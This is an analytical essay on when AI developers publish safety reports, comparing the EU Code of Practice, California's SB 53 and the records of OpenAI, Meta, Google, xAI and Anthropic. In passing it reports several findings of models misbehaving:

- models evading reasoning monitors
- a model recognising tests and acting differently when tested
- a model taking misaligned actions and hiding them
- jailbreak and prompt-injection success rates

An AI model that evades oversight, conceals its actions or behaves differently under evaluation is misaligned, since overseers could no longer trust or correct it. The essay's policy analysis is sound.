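The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers makers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model with systemic risk (roughly, risk that could affect society as a whole) on the market. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, access to the report by the time the model goes on the market.

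The signatory may miss that date by up to 15 business days if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The interim report has to explain why the company accepted the risks, in what circumstances that justification would no longer hold, how the company made the decision, and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, if it does. It doesn't have to contain the evaluation results, so on launch day the AI Office could receive the company's reasons for believing that its model is safe enough but not get the results until three weeks later.

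The Code lets a company delay only the report, not the testing. The company can hardly justify the risks on launch day without having assessed them. It might use the extra time to finish writing up the results, which was one of the pressures on rushed testers. But until the full report arrives, the regulator has to trust the company's reading of the evidence.

The full report is far more detailed than the summaries California requires. The company must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results itself. Where confidentiality allows, the company must add any available reports from outside evaluators. It can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

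The delivery rule gives the public no right to that copy. A company may send the AI Office a public link, which lets anyone read the report immediately, or use a secure channel. Publishing a summary is separate from delivering the report, and readers can easily confuse a summary of a company's policy with a summary of its results. OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as its public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the Code. That document explains how OpenAI assesses models in general and contains no results for any particular model.

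Business customers can get some documentation through another chapter of the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories keep a standard form for each model, with details such as its technical specifications, data and energy use, and provide it to the AI Office and downstream users on request. The form may help a company build a product on the model, but it isn't a substitute for the safety results.

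The Code's rules on updates are stricter than its rule for the first report. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, it must finish both the new risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. It then has five business days from a confirmed update to give the AI Office access, although the 15-day allowance can apply to updates as well. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog, which an outsider would also want when trying to date a result in a public system card.

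### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in requiring frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach. Companies that sell one model across the country have reason to want the same rules in every state.

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology has examined, calls for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law. Gallagher reports that the White House's recommendations to Congress in March instead called for overriding state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. Congress could therefore extend California's deadline to the whole country or remove it.

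### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times in 2026. The accusations are about what was missing from OpenAI's safeguards or published reports, not about late reports.

The earliest allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February with a "High" rating for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and required the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

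OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. But according to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, the safeguards depend on a condition that OpenAI can't reliably detect, which makes it a poor trigger. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the wording and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous. Whoever is right, the critics found much of their evidence in OpenAI's own safety report.

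The September allegations concern the contents of the reports. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Frontier Governance Framework has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI uses tiers from one to three to describe how serious a risk is. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all of which came out after the framework. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead.

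OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argues that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

The wording of the framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier in a system card. But OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. SB 53 requires it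 to publish a summary of the assessments it conducts under the framework, together with the results. If OpenAI placed Astra in a tier, that placement would seem to count as a result.

The omission probably makes little difference to a reader for cyber offence, because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and the framework's description of that level closely resembles tier three in the newer document. The omission matters more for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. The Astra card does contain some relevant evidence. OpenAI reports there that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

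The framework's description of tier two for loss of control includes the ability to evade such monitoring. The finding doesn't prove that Astra belongs in that tier, which requires a model to evade detection reliably across a variety of methods. But it bears directly on the tier, and the card doesn't include OpenAI's conclusion about whether Astra meets it.

No court or regulator has confirmed the nonprofit's allegations. It is unclear whether the Attorney General has opened an investigation, and SB 53 doesn't require the office to announce one. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million. Earlier in the year, Gallagher put the company's value at $730 billion, so the fine would be about 0.0004% of that. Bad publicity and the burden of a lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

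Gallagher sees a deeper problem in letting companies both write the rules and judge whether they have followed them. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, about the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a capability could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A public deadline wouldn't relieve the pressure and might add to it, because the company would have to commit to its conclusion just as it wants to launch.

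Gallagher would prefer something like financial accounting, in which an independent body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom she cites, considers SB 53's lack of detailed technical rules a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best tests. His argument is more persuasive for the choice of tests than for the reporting of results. A legislature can require companies to publish the conclusions of whatever assessments they have promised to make, even if legislators don't know which biology test is best.

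### The rules compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | What they must publish or provide | To whom | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies that volunteered | Reports with safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial test results | The public | No date | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that volunteered, initially 16 | Safety frameworks, not results for each model | The public | Before the AI Action Summit | None |
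| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | OpenAI | Details of risk assessments | The public | "When a model launches" | Up to $1 million per violation, through SB 53 |
| SB 53, basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Release date, intended uses and other basic facts | The public | Before or at deployment | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| SB 53, additional contents | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | The public | Before or at deployment | Up to $1 million per violation |
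| SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Signatories | Full risk assessment and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Depends on the AI Act, not the Code |

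## How long have labs taken to publish?

Late safety reports have mostly come out between three weeks and three months after the model's release. OpenAI took 87 days for GPT-4o in 2024, xAI took 42 for Grok 4 in 2025, and Meta took about 20 for Muse Spark in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now usually publish a system card for a major model on launch day.

Each gap in the table starts on the day the developer announced that people outside the company, other than testers, could use the model. Several publication dates, including all of Meta's, come from the reports' covers.

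| Model | First announced outside access | Safety report published | Gap in days | Developer's explanation for a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | The card would also cover speech, which wasn't ready |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 240 | None known |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | The card would come with wider access |
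| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | The first version was "experimental" |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | None known |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | With the model | 0 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, partners only | 7 April 2026 | 0 | – |
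| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 20 | None in the launch posts |
| Muse Spark, Contemplating mode | Gradually, from 8 April 2026 | 3 June 2026 | Up to 56 | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 (safety overview) | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 | – |

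### The late reports of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o with text and image input but delayed its new spoken conversation feature. On launch day, it announced that the model scored no higher than "medium" under its Preparedness Framework, and said that a system card that also covered speech would follow. Outside red teamers worked with versions of the model from March until late June, so some of the testing happened after the launch. A small group of subscribers got the speech feature on 30 July, and OpenAI published the card nine days later.

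Waiting for the speech tests is a reasonable excuse for publishing the speech results in August, but it doesn't explain the delay for text. OpenAI must have had enough evidence about text in May to assign the rating, so it could have published the text results then and added speech later.

OpenAI again announced a risk rating before publishing the system card when it released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. On 2 February 2025, it opened the tool to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, rated the underlying model "medium" risk, and promised a system card once it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card as promised on 25 February, 23 days after paying subscribers first got access.

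xAI left readers with less. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, was still able to report on 17 July, eight days after the launch, that Grok 4 had no system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but that told readers only that tests existed. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, the same date as its finished safety framework. Customers had therefore used Grok 4 for six weeks before they could read either the results or the final version of the policy for judging them.

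DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has the longest gap in the table. Its original paper on R1, a reasoning model, had no safety report. The journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version eight months later, with safety tests in the supplementary material. Because the model's weights were already public, DeepSeek could no longer withdraw it if the tests revealed a serious problem.

### When did Meta publish the Muse Spark report?

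Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research unit Meta set up in 2025. Meta opened it to the public through the Meta AI app and website on 8 April 2026, and offered selected partners a private preview through an API, which lets developers build the model into their own software. The cover of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the public release.

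Two Meta posts dated 8 April suggest an earlier date. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists the report among the work that Meta is detailing "today", and *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the full results "are available" in the report. If both posts originally contained these sentences, an earlier version of the report may have been online at launch, and 28 April may be the date of a revision.

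The rest of the evidence favours the later date. Meta can edit a post without changing the date at the top, so it could have added those sentences once the report was ready. The first post also describes the reports partly in the future tense, saying they "will detail" risk assessments and results. In its main launch announcement, Meta mentioned the stronger risk framework it was sharing that day but no safety report. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) covered the safety results on launch day and drew on a blog post for the most awkward one.

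Summer Yue, the contact person named on the report, announced separately on X that it "is out", according to the aggregator PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report detailing risk assessments*. PulseAugur doesn't date her post, but it would be odd to announce this if the report had been online since launch. Twenty days is therefore the best estimate of the delay, though an archived copy of the report from before 28 April would show that the delay was shorter.

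Meta doesn't explain in either of its 8 April posts why the report came later. Unfinished testing is an unlikely reason, because Meta describes the report as a record of its tests before deployment and of "the evidence that informed our launch decision". If so, the main results existed by 8 April. Writing and checking more than 150 pages could easily take three weeks, and so could a legal review, but Meta hasn't said whether either caused the delay.

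### What readers learned in April, and when

Readers did get some results on launch day. Kahn reported that Muse Spark had refused 98% of requests for potentially useful help with bioweapons in one test. He also reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen. This means that Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested. Meta disclosed this finding itself and said that it was not a reason to block the release.

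Another outside result on Muse Spark was public within nine days of the model's release. On 17 April, Help Net Security updated its article *Meta's Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026) with findings from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular found that Muse Spark could handle individual attack techniques but couldn't chain them into a full operation.

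The biggest omission from the launch posts concerned chemical and biological weapons. Meta had written that Muse Spark, as deployed, fell within "safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured". In the full report, Meta disclosed that without safeguards the model probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. Meta couldn't rule out that the model would then materially help someone cause a catastrophe.

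Both statements can be true, because the first describes the model with its safeguards and the second describes it without them. If a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, it hardly matters whether someone gets past its filters. But if the filters are the reason it is safe, how well they hold up is the most important result in the report, and readers needed it on launch day.

In the full report, Muse Spark refused requests about biological and chemical weapons more often than the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Meta compared it with. But on a broader test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That result shows that a persistent user had a better chance of getting a forbidden answer than the 98% refusal rate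 might suggest. The success rate for getting weapons advice from Meta AI could be different, because the test covered many other subjects and Meta ran it on the model without the product's extra protections.

Muse Spark also did badly when it worked as an agent, taking actions with software tools. On the AgentHarm benchmark, it complied with 26.0% of harmful requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. On AgentDojo, hidden instructions in the material it read hijacked it 11.7% of the time, while none of the other three models exceeded 3.0%. Meta presented these results as a baseline for the future because Meta AI didn't yet let users connect the outside tools that most of these attacks need. That is a fair point about Meta AI's users, but a partner planning to build an agent through the private preview would have had more reason to want the results in early April.

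The report also included Meta's own follow-up to Apollo's finding. Meta found that the model's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. At launch, Meta had mentioned only a "small subset" of evaluations.

On 8 April the public had Meta's conclusion, a high refusal score on bioweapons requests and one piece of bad news. Most of the other bad news came later, with the report. Outsiders also had reason to want the evidence because, as Kahn recalled, Meta had boosted the published benchmark scores of its previous model, Llama 4, by using specialised versions that most users never got. Meta was preparing to put Muse Spark into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks, so more people were due to get the model while the report was still unpublished.

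### Did California's deadline apply to Muse Spark?

SB 53's duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), more than three months before Muse Spark came out. The 20 days therefore look like a straightforward breach, but there are two reasons they may not be.

California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Muse Spark may fall below that. Meta calls it "small and fast by design" in its launch announcements and says its new training methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. That comparison doesn't reveal how much computing power Meta used to train Muse Spark. If the total was below the threshold, the law set no deadline for this model, however capable it was.

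If the total was above SB 53's threshold, Meta could argue that its launch posts satisfied the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads SB 53 as satisfied when a developer already discloses the required information in a system or model card, so the document's title doesn't matter. SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and on launch day Meta published a summary that covered each category of catastrophic risk and described Apollo's involvement. Meta could then describe the later report as detail that the law didn't require.

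The weak point in that argument is the "high risk" finding, because a summary that gives the reassuring result with safeguards but omits the alarming result without them arguably doesn't summarise the results. Meta would also have had to publish the basic items on the law's list, such as supported languages and restrictions on use, by the same day. The 20-day gap isn't good evidence that Meta broke the law, though it is easy to criticise as poor treatment of readers.

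### Muse Spark 1.1 and the Contemplating mode

Three months later, Meta published test results on the day it released a model. It released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has the same date on its cover. The update powered Meta AI and was available to outside developers through the API.

Developers could read this report on the day they got access to the updated model. Meta had rated the original model's cyber risk "moderate or lower". After the update, it could no longer rule out that the model without safeguards reached "high risk" for cyberattacks as well as for chemical and biological weapons. The model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta concluded that its safeguards brought the remaining risk back down to "moderate or lower".

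Many of the report's other results were good. The success rate of hidden instructions on AgentDojo fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. On a test of whether a model acts against the people it works for, the score (lower is better) fell from 47.7 to 1.1. A company has less reason to delay publishing results like these, so one report published on time may be weak evidence of Meta's habits.

The second report was probably also easier to write, because Meta reused the methods from the first and repeatedly refers readers to it, including for the full list of chemical and biological tests. In the first report, Meta had to explain its whole approach, under a framework it had only just updated. Any developer's first report of this kind is likely to take the longest, which suggests starting to write before the tests are finished, though it doesn't excuse a late report.

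A model with a zero in the table may still have been used before its launch. Meta states in the 1.1 report that it gave the model to "a small set of external users" before the launch, as its framework allows. Meta calls this a controlled deployment but doesn't give a date in its account of the decision, so readers can't calculate a gap from it. Such early access isn't unusual, though Meta mentioned it more plainly than other labs do, and the table doesn't count it for any model.

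Meta took longer to publish safety results for Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model reason about a problem in parallel. It announced the mode with Muse Spark on 8 April and said that it would roll out gradually. The separate safety report is dated 3 June, 56 days later. Anyone who got the mode in May had a shorter wait for the report, and anyone who got it after 3 June could read the report first. Meta found that the extra reasoning made the model better at scientific tasks that could be misused but didn't create new kinds of chemical or biological risk. It kept the "high risk" rating for the unprotected version. A reader in April could have guessed both conclusions, because Meta advertised the mode as a significant improvement on difficult tasks, but had no results to check the guess against.

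### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI published its most important conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, on 1 September in a post called *Path to Astra*. The safety overview followed on 3 September, when the rollout began, so the gap is −2 days for the rating and zero for the overview. The full system card was public by the time the Midas Project complained, later that month, about what was missing from it.

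With both GPT-4o and Astra, the rating came out first and most of the evidence later. But Astra's rating was bad news and came out while the model was still unavailable, so it served as a warning. OpenAI also published separate system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview and the finished model, so it no longer always treats a preview as too early for a report.

Anthropic's record of same-day publication covers its system cards, but not all its safety documents. The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out a few days after the launch. A delay that short matters little to most readers, but anyone who wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 might undermine its operators had to wait for the report that addressed that risk.

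### Has the law made labs faster?

Five of the eight models in the table from before 2026 had late reports, compared with two of the eight from 2026, both versions of Muse Spark. This drop is consistent with SB 53 working, but it is weak evidence that the law caused the change.

These sixteen models are not a random sample. The older ones were mostly included because people complained about them, and late reports attract far more attention than punctual ones. Even a random sample of this size would be too small to show that the law made a difference. If the law had no effect and the seven late reports were spread among the sixteen models by chance, five or more would be in the earlier group about 16% of the time.

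The mix of developers also changed. The earlier group includes xAI, DeepSeek and Google, while the later one includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The table has no 2026 models from xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, so it can't show whether the companies with the worst records improved. It also omits a possible delay at Google, where users of the updated Deep Think mode in February 2026 waited seven days for the relevant model card if Gallagher is right about which model powered it.

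The count also leaves out models with no report at all, such as GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI never published a separate card.

The law doesn't explain the timing especially well either. Anthropic published test results on launch day for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 that August, both before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after the signing but before the law took effect, so it may have been preparing for the law, or responding to criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro or to the EU's new code of practice. At Meta, the gap between release and publication fell from 20 days to zero between April and July 2026, with the California law in force throughout.

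SB 53 may still have made a difference. It gives a company's safety staff a legal argument when someone proposes to launch first and publish later, and it may have kept labs that already published promptly from becoming slower. A researcher could test this with a complete list of releases, including those without reports, from developers above and below the 10^26 threshold. The evidence for an effect would be much stronger if reports came out faster after January 2026 only for the models that the law covers. The hardest part would be identifying those models, since developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used.

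## Which event starts the clock?

Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the public could first use the model, but before releasing what it called the final version. Anthropic published its report on Claude Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, but 42 days after its own staff started using it. Critics accused both companies of breaking a promise, and both disputes were largely about which event counted as the release.

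### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the broken promises

When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, it called the model its most capable yet but published no safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published one a week later. It released a six-page model card on 16 April.

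By then critics had accused Google of breaking promises to several governments. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three promises. In a 2023 White House commitment, Google promised to publish reports on significant new public releases. Later that year it agreed to follow a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, under which developers should report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. At Seoul in 2024 it promised "public transparency" about how it carried out its safety commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

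*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Google has a good case on the wording alone, because none of the three promises set a date for publishing a model's results. A report that arrived three weeks late could still fulfil them. The charge was stronger when Nolan and Kahn published it on 9 April, because Google had not yet published a report or given a date for one.

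Google could also have argued that the White House commitment didn't apply yet because a preview isn't a public release, but its spokesperson's statement of 2 April made that difficult. The spokesperson said that Google had carried out its evaluations "before the model was released", which treats the March launch as a release. It is hard to see why the same launch wouldn't also count as a release when deciding whether the results were due.

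People also disagreed about when the gap ended. Google promised a more detailed technical report once it made the final version fully available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the six-page card "meager" and noted that it lacked important results, such as whether red teamers had managed to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. The gap was 22 days if the card counts as the safety report. If the technical report is what counts, the gap was still growing when the card came out, and under Google's plan it would keep growing until the final version was ready. Measured from that final version, the card was early and the technical report would be roughly on time.

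Bankston offered two explanations for the thin card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding back the results until all Google users had the model. The spokesperson's statement counts against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a company can truthfully say it did some testing before a release without having finished. The promise of a fuller report with the final version fits the second explanation better.

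### What a "preview" label changes

The preview label warns users that the model may change, make more mistakes than a finished product, or disappear. A sensible business won't build an important service on a preview, so the developer can withdraw it with less disruption. Google also limited what people could do with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it offered through two products for trying out new models and tools.

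These limits reduce the number of people who depend on the model, but they do much less to prevent misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to wait for the final version, and the preview may be easier to misuse if the developer is still adjusting its safeguards. Previews can also reach a large audience. Kahn and Nolan reported that Google was making Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students while still calling it a preview.

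People using a preview need test results for that version. The better argument for waiting is that the final version may behave differently. A developer that publishes a full report on the preview may then have to repeat the tests and publish again a few weeks later, and readers may apply the old results to the new model. These are real drawbacks, but manageable ones, as OpenAI showed with its two cards for GPT-5.6. Developers can put a version number on the results so that readers know which model was tested.

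The preview label has since lost much of its legal value, because California's definition of "deploy" makes no exception for previews. In 2025 there was no such law, and Google could choose which event started the clock.

### Mythos Preview's timeline

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour internal review. A new version of the company's safety framework took effect the same day. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and published the system card and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on whether the model might act against the interests of the people it works for.

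Some outsiders got the model between those dates. Anthropic writes in the update that it deployed Mythos Preview internally first and then released it to "a small set of external customers", but gives no date for that release. Its announcement of Project Glasswing, a programme to help partners secure important software, included testimonials from launch partners, which suggests that some of them had been using the model for weeks. The earlier table of release dates shows a gap of zero for Mythos Preview because it counts from the day Anthropic announced the partners' access. The gap from the day the first partner got the model is longer, probably by weeks, but outsiders can't calculate it.

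Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has two rules about when the company must publish.

Under the public-deployment rule, when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model in the latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes that report's analysis. The rule doesn't specify a number of days, so the natural reading is that the discussion is due at deployment.

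The 30-day rule is for models that Anthropic's own staff are using. Here the discussion is due "Within 30 days of determining" that such a model is in scope. A model is in scope if Anthropic determines that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". A footnote limits this to risks from four abilities:

- helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons
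- helping better-equipped groups to make new ones
- sabotaging the work of an organisation that relies on the model
- automating research in fields where very fast progress would be dangerous

Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company is automatically in scope.

Some readers of the policy concluded that Anthropic had broken the public-deployment rule and might also have broken the 30-day rule, two claims that require different evidence.

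### Were the launch partners "the public"?

Anthropic states in the system card that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest risk report, and no one disputes this. The argument is about the words "publicly deploy", which Anthropic doesn't define in its timing rules.

If any release outside the company counts as a public deployment, the discussion was due when the first partner got the model, and Anthropic published it late, probably by weeks. If a deployment is public only when ordinary people can use the model, Anthropic never publicly deployed Mythos Preview, and this rule never required it to publish anything. If the announcement on 7 April counts as the public deployment, Anthropic published the discussion on the day it was due.

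The critics' best evidence comes from the system card. Anthropic cited the public-deployment rule to explain why it was publishing a risk discussion, but replaced "publicly deploy" with "release". It also wrote that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners". These passages suggest that Anthropic thought a release to partners triggered the rule. If so, it is hard to explain why giving the model to partners in April did so when giving it to other partners earlier had not.

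But in a footnote to the same card, Anthropic says it renamed a section it used to call "Release decision process" because "the model has not been released". The company therefore used "release" in two incompatible ways. It may have copied the passage about the rule from an earlier card, or drafted it while it still expected a general release, so the passage's wording is weak evidence either way.

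The ordinary meaning of "publicly" favours Anthropic. Members of the public could not sign up for Mythos Preview, and few people would call a product public because selected companies had it under terms that restricted its use. Critics can reply that this leaves a gap in the policy, since a lab could give a powerful model to dozens of companies that maintain much of the world's software without triggering the public-deployment rule. That is a good reason to rewrite the rule, but not strong evidence that Anthropic broke it. The gap is also a little smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's staff would normally be using such a model too, and their use, unlike the partners', could trigger the 30-day rule.

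The charge is therefore unproven, and it is probably wrong on the plainest reading of the rule. Critics can still fairly complain that the company set a deadline without defining the event it is counted from.

### When did the 30 days begin?

The 30-day period starts when Anthropic determines that the model is in scope. Outsiders cannot observe that decision, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

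The deadline depends on whether and when Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was in scope. If it decided on 24 February, the discussion was due by 26 March and came 12 days late. If it decided on 8 March or later, the discussion was on time. If it never decided, there was no deadline. Anthropic does not appear to have said which of these is true.

Whether the model should have been in scope depends on what "significant" means. Anthropic concludes in the risk update that the overall risk from misalignment is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Some readers think this put the model in scope, since a higher risk than before goes "above and beyond" the risk from the public models. Others answer that a very low risk isn't significant, even if it is higher than the last model's.

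Two facts support the critics. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold its first 24-hour review before wide internal use. It also acknowledges in the card that the model's new capabilities could significantly affect its earlier assessment of this risk, which is why it wrote a separate update. But Anthropic addresses the increase fairly directly. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing, but it judged that this did not imply "a significantly elevated risk" of serious harm. A company that believed this in March could honestly have left the model out of scope.

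The automatic condition doesn't clearly identify which event starts the clock either. Anthropic used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, including for research and for training other models, sometimes with little human involvement. That is close to large-scale autonomous research, but the condition requires full autonomy, and Anthropic judged that the model could not yet speed up AI research dramatically.

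So the evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic missed this deadline, and outsiders can't settle this without the company's internal records. An outside reviewer may eventually see those records, because the policy requires Anthropic to commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could ask when Anthropic assessed the model's scope and what it concluded.

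The design of the rule is a bigger problem than the possible 12 days. A developer that is unsure whether its model poses a significant risk has no deadline for deciding, and the public waits longest in those cases. Starting the 30 days when internal use begins would fix this. The developer would then have a month to decide whether the model was in scope, and either publish the discussion or state that it didn't think one was necessary.

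### How Anthropic changed the rules

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect five days before the announcement. It kept both deadlines but changed which internal models were in scope. A model now qualified if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the models "covered by a prior Risk Report". Previously, the comparison was with Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's changelog doesn't mention this change. It lists three other points and describes the remaining edits as minor ones for style or clarity.

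The new wording probably made no difference to Mythos Preview, although the timing looks bad. The latest risk report covered Opus 4.6, which was also a public model, so the comparison in April was much the same under either version. The new wording also took effect on 2 April, too late to excuse missing a deadline of 26 March. The change matters more for later models. Once a risk report covers an unreleased model, Anthropic can compare the next internal model with that one instead of with a weaker public model. This is reasonable, because readers already have the analysis of the unreleased model, but it is a substantive change and Anthropic should have listed it in the changelog.

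Anthropic revised the rules again in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026. Under the section "Off-cycle updates", the 30-day rule applies to an internal model only if its risks "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, in a risk report, a system card or elsewhere. Only the risks of misalignment and automated research now count, and those of chemical and biological weapons no longer do.

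| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the 30 days | Anthropic determines that an internal model is in scope | The same | Anthropic determines that an internal model meets the test |
| Which risks count | Weapons, sabotage and automated research | The same | Misalignment and automated research |
| What the model is compared with | Public models | Models in a prior risk report | All models whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly |
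| How large the difference must be | "Significant risks above and beyond" | "Significant risks beyond" | Risks that "significantly exceed" the others |

The July wording resolves the argument about "significant" in Anthropic's favour by requiring the increase in risk itself to be significant. But the 30 days still start when the company makes its own determination, and the section sets no date for making one. It also leaves "publicly deploy" undefined.

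Anthropic also changed its risk reports, which now describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explains that these reports should be more thorough than system cards, which is harder when it has to add very recent developments at short notice. With the earlier cutoff, a report can omit a model that staff began using in the previous month. Risk reports come out only every three to six months, so any such model that can't wait for the next one has to be covered under the 30-day rule.

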